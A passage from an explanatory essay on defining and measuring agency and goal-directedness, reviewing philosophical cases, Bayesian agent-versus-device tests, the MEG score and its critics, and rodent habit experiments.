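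Millikan discusses a similar accidental double and accepts that its heart is not for pumping and that its scratching has no function, even when it scratches an itch. She compares the double to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. She adds that her case doesn't depend only on how unlikely such a double is. Litmus paper might turn red without acid in some strange situation, but that wouldn't change what acidity is.

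This is a reasonable defence of a definition of function, but it works less well for agency. Swampman would step out of the way of a car and look for water when thirsty, and anyone who denied that he had goals would predict his behaviour badly. Under Millikan's account, he may also soon acquire functions. Her definition covers learned behaviour, so if he finds that a certain path leads to water and takes it again for that reason, the repeated behaviour has the kind of history she requires.

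Most of the other accounts' verdicts are straightforward. Swampman's heart has a function on Cummins's account because it contributes to his circulation, and on the self-maintenance account because it helps keep him alive. He meets the three conditions for agency and would survive relocation as well as anyone else. On Potter and Mitchell's account, he would start with no history and acquire one as he learned.

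### A machine that doesn't maintain itself

A target-seeking torpedo is almost the reverse of Swampman. It has a clear origin and corrects its course toward a ship, but reaching its goal destroys it. It has a function under Millikan's definition because its designers made it to hit ships. Training might similarly give a game-playing policy a function. Cummins could also assign functions to the torpedo's sensor and rudder by explaining how they help it steer.

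The torpedo fails the tests based on self-maintenance because it doesn't build or repair itself, and hitting the ship does nothing to keep it going. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that people often call robots agents only because their parts are joined together or an observer finds their behaviour useful or coherent. On this view, a miss counts as a failure only because the navy wanted a hit.

The ship's crew would still be wise to treat the torpedo as something that is trying to hit them, since it will change course if the ship does, even if everyone who designed it is dead. If an agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, the self-maintenance tests' classification of the torpedo as a non-agent looks like a false negative. Defenders of the tests can reply that they want to know whose goal it is, which is a fair question but a different one from whether the torpedo's behaviour is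 directed at a goal.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is a harder case. It needs charge to drive and has to drive to recharge, so each process would stop without the other. Returning to the charger helps to maintain both. Read literally, the definition in *Defining Agency* could cover the robot, even though it can't repair a broken wheel. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues add that regulation must emerge from the system as a whole, and can't come from a separate controller that follows a fixed norm. This would exclude a robot whose program sends it back whenever its battery falls to 15%. They admit that the requirement is difficult to spell out. An observer who didn't know how the robot worked would also have to open it up to apply the requirement.

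## Comparing a goal explanation with a mechanical one

An observer who can't see inside a system can still record what it does and compare two explanations of its behavior. One is a rule that turns inputs into actions. The other is a goal, from which the observer predicts whatever actions would serve it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation of the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device". The
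calculation is a mathematical counterpart of Dennett's intentional stance.

Some informal examples illustrate the comparison. A falling stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. By this standard, the network is a good candidate for an agent, even if it no longer learns.

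The same reasoning often excludes the ball in the bowl. If the ball rolls past the lowest point and swings back, anyone who says "it wants to be at the bottom" has to count every overshoot as a mistake, whereas mechanics predicts the overshoot. A ball in honey never overshoots, so it is closer to the thermostat.

### The calculation

The observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal to try. Orseau and colleagues therefore combine many of each into a mixture, which is a weighted average of their predictions:

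D = sum over all rules of (weight of the rule × probability it gives to the recorded actions)

A = sum over all goals of (weight of the goal × probability that a system with this goal takes the recorded actions)

P(agent | record) = ½A / (½A + ½D) = A / (A + D)

The last line is Bayes' rule. The two values of 1/2 are the prior probabilities of "agent" and "device", which the observer treats as equally likely before seeing any behaviour. The weights inside each mixture are also priors.

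Another prior covers how often the system makes mistakes. A system with a given goal takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε, and one of the others with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. A system can therefore make mistakes and still count as an agent.

In principle, the device mixture could include every rule that a computer can follow, with the weight halved for each extra bit in the rule's description. But one of those rules is a general-purpose planner, so any agent can be described as a device by combining the planner with the agent's goal, which adds a fixed number of bits to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. That may make almost everything look like an agent, because the agent mixture isn't penalised for the time its planning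 takes. Their remedy is to double the penalty for the length of a goal's description, which seems rather arbitrary.

### Balloons in a gridworld

The experiments took place in a simple grid maze, where a triangle could move up, down, left or right. The maze contained red, green, blue and magenta balloons, one of each, and the agent mixture had four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. The rules in the device mixture could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion rules that always make the same move in the same situation.

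The device mixture updates its probabilities as the record grows. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, the mixture assigns each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move there every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

Orseau and colleagues report the fit as a negative log-likelihood, which is the negative of the natural logarithm of the probability of the recorded actions. A lower value means a better fit.

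| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for "device" |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for "agent" |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for "agent" |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for "device" |

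The odds are e raised to the difference between the two scores. For the straight route, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940. An observer who initially believed that only one system in a hundred is an agent would divide this by 99, leaving odds of about 9.5 to 1.

The slow route produces much higher odds than the straight one, although the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. The odds measure how much evidence the record contains, not how goal-directed the system is, and a long route can provide more evidence even if it is inefficient.

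The random run shows a weakness of comparing only two explanations. "Device" beats "agent" by 12 to 1, but both mixtures do worse than giving each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step, which would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6.

In a further run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. No single goal explains this well. The agent mixture scored 92.14 and the device mixture 64.49, so the odds were about a trillion to 1 against an agent. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Its score improved to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

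People often switch goals partway through a task, so it is reasonable to allow for changes of mind. But the triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, and the verdict changed because the observer considered a different kind of agent, one that could switch goals.

### Goals that are not on the list

This dependence on the observer's assumptions makes the test unreliable for strange systems. If the triangle had been guarding an empty corner, none of the four goals would have predicted its moves well, and its success at guarding the corner would have counted against its being an agent. The agent mixture scored worse on the circling triangle (37.48) than random guessing did (34.7), but this shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon, and it might have been on patrol.

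Including every possible goal creates a different problem. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that any behaviour without randomness is the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. The goal can simply reward whatever the system does, like the empty utility functions that any test has to rule out. They present this as a challenge for any attempt to recognise agents from behaviour, including the Bayesian comparison.

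Giving complicated goals less weight is a partial answer. A goal that spells out every action takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so it gets very little weight. But the length of a description depends on the language used. "Go to the magenta balloon" is short because the observer already has a word for the balloon, while the goal of an unfamiliar organism might involve a chemical the observer has never thought to measure.

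*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also uses Bayes' rule to compare agents with devices, but starts from randomly generated reward functions. This avoids choosing the goals by hand, although most random functions are unlikely to resemble any real system's goal.

The treatment of mistakes is also too simple for many agents, because it makes all the wrong actions in a given situation equally likely. A weak chess player makes particular kinds of mistakes, such as taking a piece that turns out to be bait, and may lose every game against a strong opponent while trying hard to win. A better model would have to include the player's false beliefs about the position.

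### Simple behaviour and the rock in the pipe

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this approach can't identify agents with very few possible behaviours. Under this approach, a goal is a good explanation if it compresses a complicated pattern of behaviour into a few words, but behaviour as simple as a single yes-or-no choice can't be compressed further.

Suppose a system is always in the same situation and can go only left or right, and the observer considers two goals, being on the left and being on the right. If the system goes left n times in a row, the gridworld formulas give this record a probability of 1/(n + 1) under both the goal mixture and the mechanical mixture. The odds between the two explanations therefore remain 1 to 1 however long the observer watches, and the observer cannot tell a person who badly wants to be on the left from a wheel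 that turns only one way.

Kenton and colleagues also object that the test considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is then optimal for reducing the flow of water, so the test might classify it as an agent.

One reply is that a system passes only if a goal predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. The rule "it stays where it is" is very short and predicts the rock's behaviour perfectly, so the test should give roughly even odds or favour "device". Dennett similarly dismissed the idea that a lectern wants to stay put.

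This reply is less convincing for an object whose complicated behaviour suits a goal by accident. Any mechanical description of it would be long, so the goal explanation would be preferred. Such accidents are presumably rare, but a record of behaviour can't rule one out. Kenton and colleagues would instead ask whether the rock would adapt to a wider pipe, and it wouldn't.

### Goals in a cellular automaton

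Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer knows where the system ends and which events are its inputs and actions. Nothing in a cellular automaton marks that boundary. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, proposed a way to assign goals without a marked boundary. The aim was to apply preference utilitarianism, the ethical view that everyone's preferences should be satisfied as far as possible, to a world made only of cells, which requires working out which patterns of cells have preferences.

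Oesterheld defines a structure as a finite set of cells with particular values, and applies Bayes' rule to a structure that exists at a given time step:

P(goal | structure) = P(structure | goal) × P(goal) / P(structure)

The goal is a utility function over the whole history of the automaton. P(structure | goal) is the probability that an approximately rational being with that goal would have chosen to put this structure there. The being need not exist. Oesterheld uses it to interpret a structure's goal as the purpose for which someone might have chosen the structure.

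A goal explains a structure poorly if almost any structure would achieve it. Entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to increase whatever structures are present, so increasing it shouldn't count as a structure's goal. Suppose 500 different structures would serve one goal equally well and only two would serve another. A rational chooser would pick any particular structure with a probability of 1/500 for the first goal and 1/2 for the second. If the goals are equally plausible beforehand, a structure that serves both is 250 times as likely to have the second.

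A goal that only this exact structure could achieve would score higher still, because the structure would have a probability of 1 given that goal. The prior, P(goal), is meant to offset this advantage by favouring goals with short descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, the tailor-made goal scores lower overall than the goal that two structures could achieve whenever its description is more than one bit longer.

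An observer could ask how many other arrangements of a Lenia pattern's cells would survive. If nearly all of them would fade away or spread without limit, the goal "keep this kind of pattern going" would explain the pattern relatively well. There is no separate category for devices, but a structure with no particular purpose should get a high probability only for utility functions that give every outcome the same value.

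Nobody can run this test as it stands. It requires a sum over every possible utility function, and Oesterheld acknowledges that the suggested prior can't be computed even in theory. It also requires an exact account of rational choice, on which decision theorists disagree. Oesterheld adds that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the ethical calculation, and that this is hard to check because the calculation is hard to compute.

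### What behaviour leaves open

An observer who has correctly identified a system's goal may still be unable to tell from its behaviour what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make prediction easier by assuming that the observer can measure the utility the system is trying to maximise, and that the system has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the environment where it is observed. They then ask what the observer can work out about the system's choices in a new environment.

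The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the new environment, all patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original environment, 40% of patients were already at that level. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. The other 60% had a different blood pressure, so the record doesn't show how they would respond at that level.

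If the patients whose responses are unknown all respond to B and none to A, then B works for 80% of patients overall and A for only 40%. If they all respond to A and none to B, then A works for everyone and B for 20%. The AI could believe either of these, or something in between, without contradicting the record. Bellot and colleagues construct two complete models of the world that fit the record equally well. A works for 80% of patients and B for 20% in the first model, while A works for 40% and B for 80% in the second. An AI that wants to help as many patients as possible would choose A under the first model and B under the second.

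Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour requires an assumption about its beliefs, and a wrong assumption can make a consistent agent look erratic. An observer who expected the AI to choose A and saw it choose B might conclude that it had stopped trying to help patients, when it might only have a different belief about the drug.

The uncertainty is smaller if the new conditions were common in the record. If 90% of patients had already been at the new blood pressure, the unknown responses could change the difference between the treatments by at most 10 percentage points. But if the AI learns that something affecting the patients has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

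The system's real goal may also differ from the one the observer measures. The medical AI might have its own idea of health, which usually but not always agrees with the patients' test results. In the original example, the advantage of A over B, as the AI sees it, could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. If the AI regards patients as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the test results are good, the range widens to between −64 and +82 points. With no assumption about how the two goals are related, the range is −100 to +100, so the observer can learn nothing about the AI's choice from the record.

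These are limits on what any method could infer, and actual methods may do worse. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) trained neural networks to infer the motivations and belief systems of language-model agents from their actions. Accuracy for belief systems levelled off at 24%, and a network with three times as many parameters did no better. The task is hard partly because one action can serve many purposes. An agent that helps another may be altruistic, expect a favour in return or be building a coalition.

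Bellot and colleagues proved that watching a system in several environments, including ones where an experimenter has set some of the conditions, can give tighter limits than watching it in one. In the medical example, testing both treatments on patients whose blood pressure the drug had already fixed would show directly which one works better.

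## Scoring how well a utility function predicts behaviour

The odds in *Agents and Devices* show how sure an observer can be that a system has a goal, not how closely its behaviour follows that goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for the latter, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a utility function predicts a system's actions than chance does. Like the Bayesian comparison, MEG builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

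Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell which side it is on, and then moves left or right. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decisions and the target. The observer draws a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which. Here the decision is the mouse's movement, and the target is whether it gets the cheese. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
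2. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Subtract the score that pure chance would get.

The second step needs some explanation, because many policies would get the cheese 80% of the time. One mouse might always find it on the left but only 60% of the time on the right. The most random policy with this success rate goes to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides. Using it as the model means assuming nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

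P(action) = e^(β × utility of the action) / sum of e^(β × utility) over all actions

The number β is called the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the policy is completely random. As β rises, the policy chooses the best action more reliably, and if β is negative, it favours the worst. For this mouse, the best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8 for moving toward the cheese.

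The quality of a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual moves:

goal model: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

pure chance: ln 0.5 = −0.69

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model gives each move the mouse makes a probability of 1, and ln 1 is 0. The score is then 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two moves.

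Watching the 80% mouse for longer makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't raise it. The evidence still accumulates, because each trial adds an average of 0.19 to the natural logarithm of the odds. After 24 trials, the odds in favour of the goal model over pure chance would typically be about 100 to 1.

In a task with several moves, the value of each move depends on the later ones, so the algorithm works backwards from the last. It raises β if the model gets less average utility than the real system and lowers β if the model gets more, until the two match. The total score is the sum of the scores for each move, so longer tasks allow higher scores.

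MEG also models mistakes more realistically than *Agents and Devices* does, because it assigns a lower probability to mistakes that would lose the system more utility.

### Seeking and avoiding

MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties of the score. One is that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. A mouse should not seem keener on cheese because the observer assigns it a utility of 2 instead of 1. With simpler methods that fix β at 1, doubling the utilities improves the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018 for a mouse that always gets the cheese, although the mouse behaves the same way. MEG avoids this because it chooses the best β for each utility function, and doubling the utilities halves that β.

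The multiplier can also be negative, which turns "get the cheese" into "avoid the cheese". A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, just like one that reliably gets it. This makes more sense if the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident than if it measures pursuit, because a mouse that never stumbles on the cheese is clearly responding to it. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving a minus sign to any policy that does worse than chance, but they leave it out for simplicity.

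The score also has fixed limits. It can't be negative, because the models always include the completely random policy, which predicts exactly as well as chance. It can't exceed the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options in each. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. If several actions are equally good, the score is lower. Suppose two of four directions lead to the cheese equally fast. A mouse that always takes the same one scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 instead of ln 4 = 1.39, because its goal doesn't explain why it prefers that direction over the other.

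Behaviour can score zero without being random. A mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so a utility function based on getting the cheese doesn't help predict its movements.

Finally, a system scores zero for anything its decisions can't affect. If every policy achieves the same average utility, the most random way to achieve it is to act completely at random, so the only model available predicts no better than chance.

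### When the goal is unknown

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, they can score every function in a class and keep the highest score. They can also name just a target variable and include every utility function of that variable. For the mouse, these functions can favour cheese, favour no cheese or be indifferent, and the first two always get equal scores.

For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network as the utility function and adjust it together with β. The adjustment may stop before it finds the best function, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

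They also proved a theorem that limits how far ahead an observer must look. If a system's decisions can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, the system scores at least as high for tomorrow's outcome as for next week's, provided the observer considers every utility function over each outcome. A system that is planning for next week should therefore show signs of it in how it affects tomorrow's outcome.

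### Experiments beside a cliff

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, the wind has a 30% chance of also pushing the agent up one square. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

The first experiment tested policies that chose the best move except for a fixed share of random moves. MacDermott and colleagues calculated one score for the known goal and another for the best utility function that the neural network could find:

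| Share of random moves | Score for the known goal | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes more random. But the known-goal score is already very low at 10% randomness, compared with 37.8 for a policy with no random moves. This is probably because random steps beside a cliff greatly reduce utility. The model can only do as badly as the real policy if β is low, and it then predicts far too many mistakes elsewhere. The neural network can avoid this problem by finding a utility function under which the same mistakes lose less utility. MEG's treatment of mistakes is therefore a disadvantage when a system's mistakes are unrelated to how much utility they lose, as when a robot has a faulty motor.

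In the second experiment, all the policies were optimal, but the goal became easier because it covered more squares:

| Length of the goal region | Score for the known goal | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score generally falls, apart from a small rise at the end, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the policy is trying to reach it. The other score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal region, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the real goal does. An observer who assumed that the highest-scoring function was the system's goal would be wrong.

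In the first row, the lower bound on the best function's score is 37.8 if the class of functions includes the real goal, but the network averaged only 34.3 over several runs.

### Chance is a weak rival

MEG compares a goal only with chance, not with a mechanical rule, so simple devices can easily score well. Suppose an observer treats each small movement of a ball in a honey-coated bowl as a choice between two directions, with closeness to the bottom as the utility. The ball always moves toward the bottom, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69 per step. A thermostat that always switches the heater the right way does equally well. *E. coli*, treated the same way, scores only 0.0008 per move, because 52% of its half-second moves go toward the chemical.

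*Agents and Devices* tests a mechanical description of the ball against a goal-directed one, but MEG does not. An observer could refuse to count the ball's movement as a decision, but nothing in MEG justifies this, because any variable in the model can be a candidate decision. A high score is therefore much more useful for comparing systems that already seem to make choices than for finding out whether an unfamiliar system makes any.

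MEG covers trained policies that no longer learn, since it measures only how well a goal predicts their actions. The CliffWorld policies were all fixed rules of this kind.

### What the observer has to supply

To score a system, an observer needs a recording of its behaviour and a way to run other policies in the same environment, to see how they would have performed. Running them is easy in a computer game, but nobody can make a honeybee colony follow an arbitrary policy, so an observer would need a realistic simulation. Even with one, the calculation may take too long if the environment has many variables.

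The choice of target matters just as much. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces. They prefer targets that leave out the actions, such as positions on a grid. But if the observer leaves out the variable the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

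For a language-model agent, the target has to include the instructions. Suppose users tell an agent to go left on half of its decisions and right on the other half, and it always obeys. If the target is only where the agent ends up, the agent seems to have no preference and scores zero. Adding the instruction to the target lets a utility function reward following it, and the agent then scores 0.69 per decision.

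A policy's score can also depend on the situations it encounters. Two policies might differ only in their first move, which takes one to a maze that it solves perfectly and the other to a room where it wanders at random. They would get very different scores, even though both would behave the same way in either place. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests which change the environment's rules might separate real goals from those that just happen to fit the behaviour.

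Researchers who study language models have so far drawn on MEG's ideas more than they have computed the score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites MEG but compares an agent's moves with the optimal ones instead. The agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in text-based mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

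However, the agent seemed drawn to keys that served no purpose. When a maze contained a key but no door, it collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led toward the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. If it would otherwise have chosen each route equally often, this gives a MEG score of about 0.06 for collecting the key, roughly a third of the 80% mouse's score for cheese. Measuring only progress toward the goal square would miss this preference.

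MacDermott and colleagues also hoped to use utility functions that take a network's internal activity as input. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar method, which calculates the value of each state from the model's internal activity and turns these values into action probabilities with the same formula that MEG uses for a single decision. But this method is meant to identify which states the agent values, not to measure how much better than chance those values predict its actions.

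### Absent cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard make the most direct criticism of MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They first remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. Every strategy for getting cheese is then equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one wandering about. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it would count any agent as directed toward anything outside its influence.

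The theorem about influence contradicts this conclusion, because both mice score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The scores are equal, but a score of zero doesn't make any of the behaviours goal-directed. The example instead shows that MEG can miss a real goal. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there has a goal, and MEG misses it, just as feedback tests miss the knight's search for the Grail. An observer could put some cheese in the grid or choose a different target, such as how many squares the mouse has checked.

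Rajcic and Søgaard accept that replacing the mouse with a stone is not a problem either. A stone has only one option, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0.

They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They are less sure that the theorem applies here, because the mouse's movement arguably affects how it reaches the black hole. As stated, the theorem covers only models with no causal path from the decision to the utility. But its proof requires only that every policy have the same average utility, which is also true here, so the mouse scores zero whether or not the observer draws such a path in the diagram. Under a different utility function that also depended on how soon the mouse fell in, its choices could affect the utility and the score could be positive.

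Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a measure that accounts for a system's abilities might handle such cases better. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* gives 0 for random performance, 1 for the best performance that the system's abilities allow, and a negative score for doing worse than random. Unlike MEG, it separates a system that can't do a task from one that doesn't try. But it doesn't help with the black hole, where random performance is also the best possible, so 0 and 1 would mark the same result.

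The next example has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. If each decision depends on the other, the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG does not allow. Dividing time into smaller steps removes the loop, since a mouse can respond only to what the other has already done. The observer can then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese to mislead the second, a model that includes the second mouse's reaction could predict the bluff.

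Under this solution, the score applies only to a mouse facing this particular rival. If the rival learns to see through the bluff, the observer has to start again. Calculating how both mice would reason about each other quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. The objection is therefore serious for practical use, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group of interacting agents as a single agent if treating the group as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The paper excludes trivial agents, such as those with a constant utility function, by requiring the agent's behaviour to change in response to some change in how the rest of the system works.

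In one simulation, 1,000 citizens across five countries voted on how much to pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same, this reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when each country adopted the median vote, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The approach is separate from MEG, but an observer might use a similar test to judge whether a honeybee colony acts as one agent, by checking whether a single goal for the colony predicts its choices after the individual bees' preferences change.

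### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in the cheese, or not to be hungry. The theorem about influence doesn't rule out any of these goals, because the mouse can affect all of them.

Experiments can rule out some possible goals. Suppose the mouse has cheddar on one side and brie on the other, and goes to the cheddar 80% of the time. It scores 0.19 for "get cheddar" and zero for "get cheese", since it gets cheese either way. But it might want only mature cheddar, or cheddar only when it is hungry, and each new experiment leaves other versions of the goal untested. If two goals require the same actions in every situation the observer can arrange, their scores will always be equal.

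MEG's own results strengthen this objection. In CliffWorld, a goal narrower than the real one got the higher score. The theorem about tomorrow and next week raises a similar problem. If reaching the cheese is the mouse's only way to avoid hunger, the mouse will score at least as high for reaching the cheese as for avoiding hunger, even if avoiding hunger is all it cares about. The score therefore can't show which of the two is the mouse's ultimate goal.

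Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They want researchers to use such measures only in suitable settings and to state their assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more positive about such measures because they make the observer's interpretation explicit. It adds that they show only that some objective fits the behaviour, not that the objective is the agent's own.

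The conclusion is right about the choice of goals and variables, but wrong if it means that the scores are a matter of opinion. Two observers who agree on the decisions, the target and the environment will calculate the same 0.19 for the mouse, and either could be wrong about what it does next. In Dennett's terms, how well the intentional stance works is still an objective fact.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch many agents interact in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence without first assuming a goal. But the observer would still need some idea of what the system is heading for in order to recognise persistence.

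## Changing what actions lead to

A rat may press a lever for food because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever triggers the movement after food has strengthened that connection many times. Both kinds of rat could press in the same way, so the goal "get food" would predict their behaviour equally well. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the consequences. If the rat no longer wants the food, or if pressing no longer produces any, a rat that presses to get food should press less, while one that reacts to the lever should carry on, at least until new experience weakens the connection.

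### Spoiling the reward

In 1981, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson ran such an experiment by making the food unpleasant, a procedure called outcome devaluation. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The rats earned 50 pellets at one press each and another 50 at an average of nine presses each, according to Nelson (2006) in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Adams and Dickinson then paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. After several pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets. Control rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When both groups had access to the lever again, the rats with the aversion pressed it less than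 the controls did.

The lever produced no pellets during this final test, so their unpleasant taste could not directly discourage pressing. The rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces pellets, and that pellets had become unpleasant.

Long training can remove this sensitivity. Nelson describes a 1982 study in which Adams rewarded every press and stopped training after 100 pellets for some rats and 500 for others. Adams then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets. In the test without pellets, the aversion reduced pressing in the rats trained with 100 pellets but not in those trained with 500. When the lever produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less in both groups. The long-trained rats had therefore learned to dislike the pellets, but their pressing had become a habit that this dislike didn't affect in the earlier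 test.

An observer can't infer a habit from long practice alone, because habit formation also depends on how rewards are earned. Rats form habits more slowly when extra presses bring extra food than when food becomes available only after a certain time, however fast they press. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats earned alcohol for about one press in three. Even after at least 100 training sessions, they pressed less if they had just had free access to alcohol. Nelson also cites experiments in which rats that had learned several actions for different rewards stayed sensitive to changes in the rewards' value despite long training.

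### Breaking the link

Another procedure, contingency degradation, leaves the reward as attractive as before but weakens or reverses its connection with the action. Psychologists measure this connection as:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

ΔP is 0 if the reward is equally likely with or without the action, and negative if the action makes the reward less likely. In a 1998 study that Nelson describes, rats pressed two levers for pellets. A sugar solution arrived at random, about every 30 seconds, but pressing one lever delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press that lever less, but rats that had earned 360 on each did not.

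In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used both procedures on 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After basic training, some mice had two days on the final reward schedule and others had seven. The team then let each mouse drink as much as it wanted of one flavour before giving it ten minutes with a lever that no longer delivered drinks. Mice with two days on the final schedule pressed less if they had just had the flavour they used to work for, while mice with seven days pressed equally often either way. In another test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. The mice with more training pressed more and so received fewer drinks.

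When the team inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the long-trained mice became sensitive to both changes again. They had apparently kept the knowledge they needed, although their earlier behaviour didn't show it. Failing the test therefore shows that a particular behaviour no longer depends on its consequences, but the animal may still be capable of pursuing a goal.

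Habits are harder to induce in people, at least in a laboratory. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, had students press keys for rewards when certain shapes appeared. During training, pressing had a 60% chance of earning a reward and waiting had none, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, waiting had a 90% chance, so ΔP was −0.3. In the first experiment, with 50 students, responses fell from 0.88 to 0.36 per second for a shape with six blocks of training and from 0.90 to 0.38 for one with 24 blocks. Neither this experiment nor two further ones found an effect of extra training.

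### A definition based on adaptation

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to systems of any kind. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock in the pipe can't adapt to such a change, but a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would adjust them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

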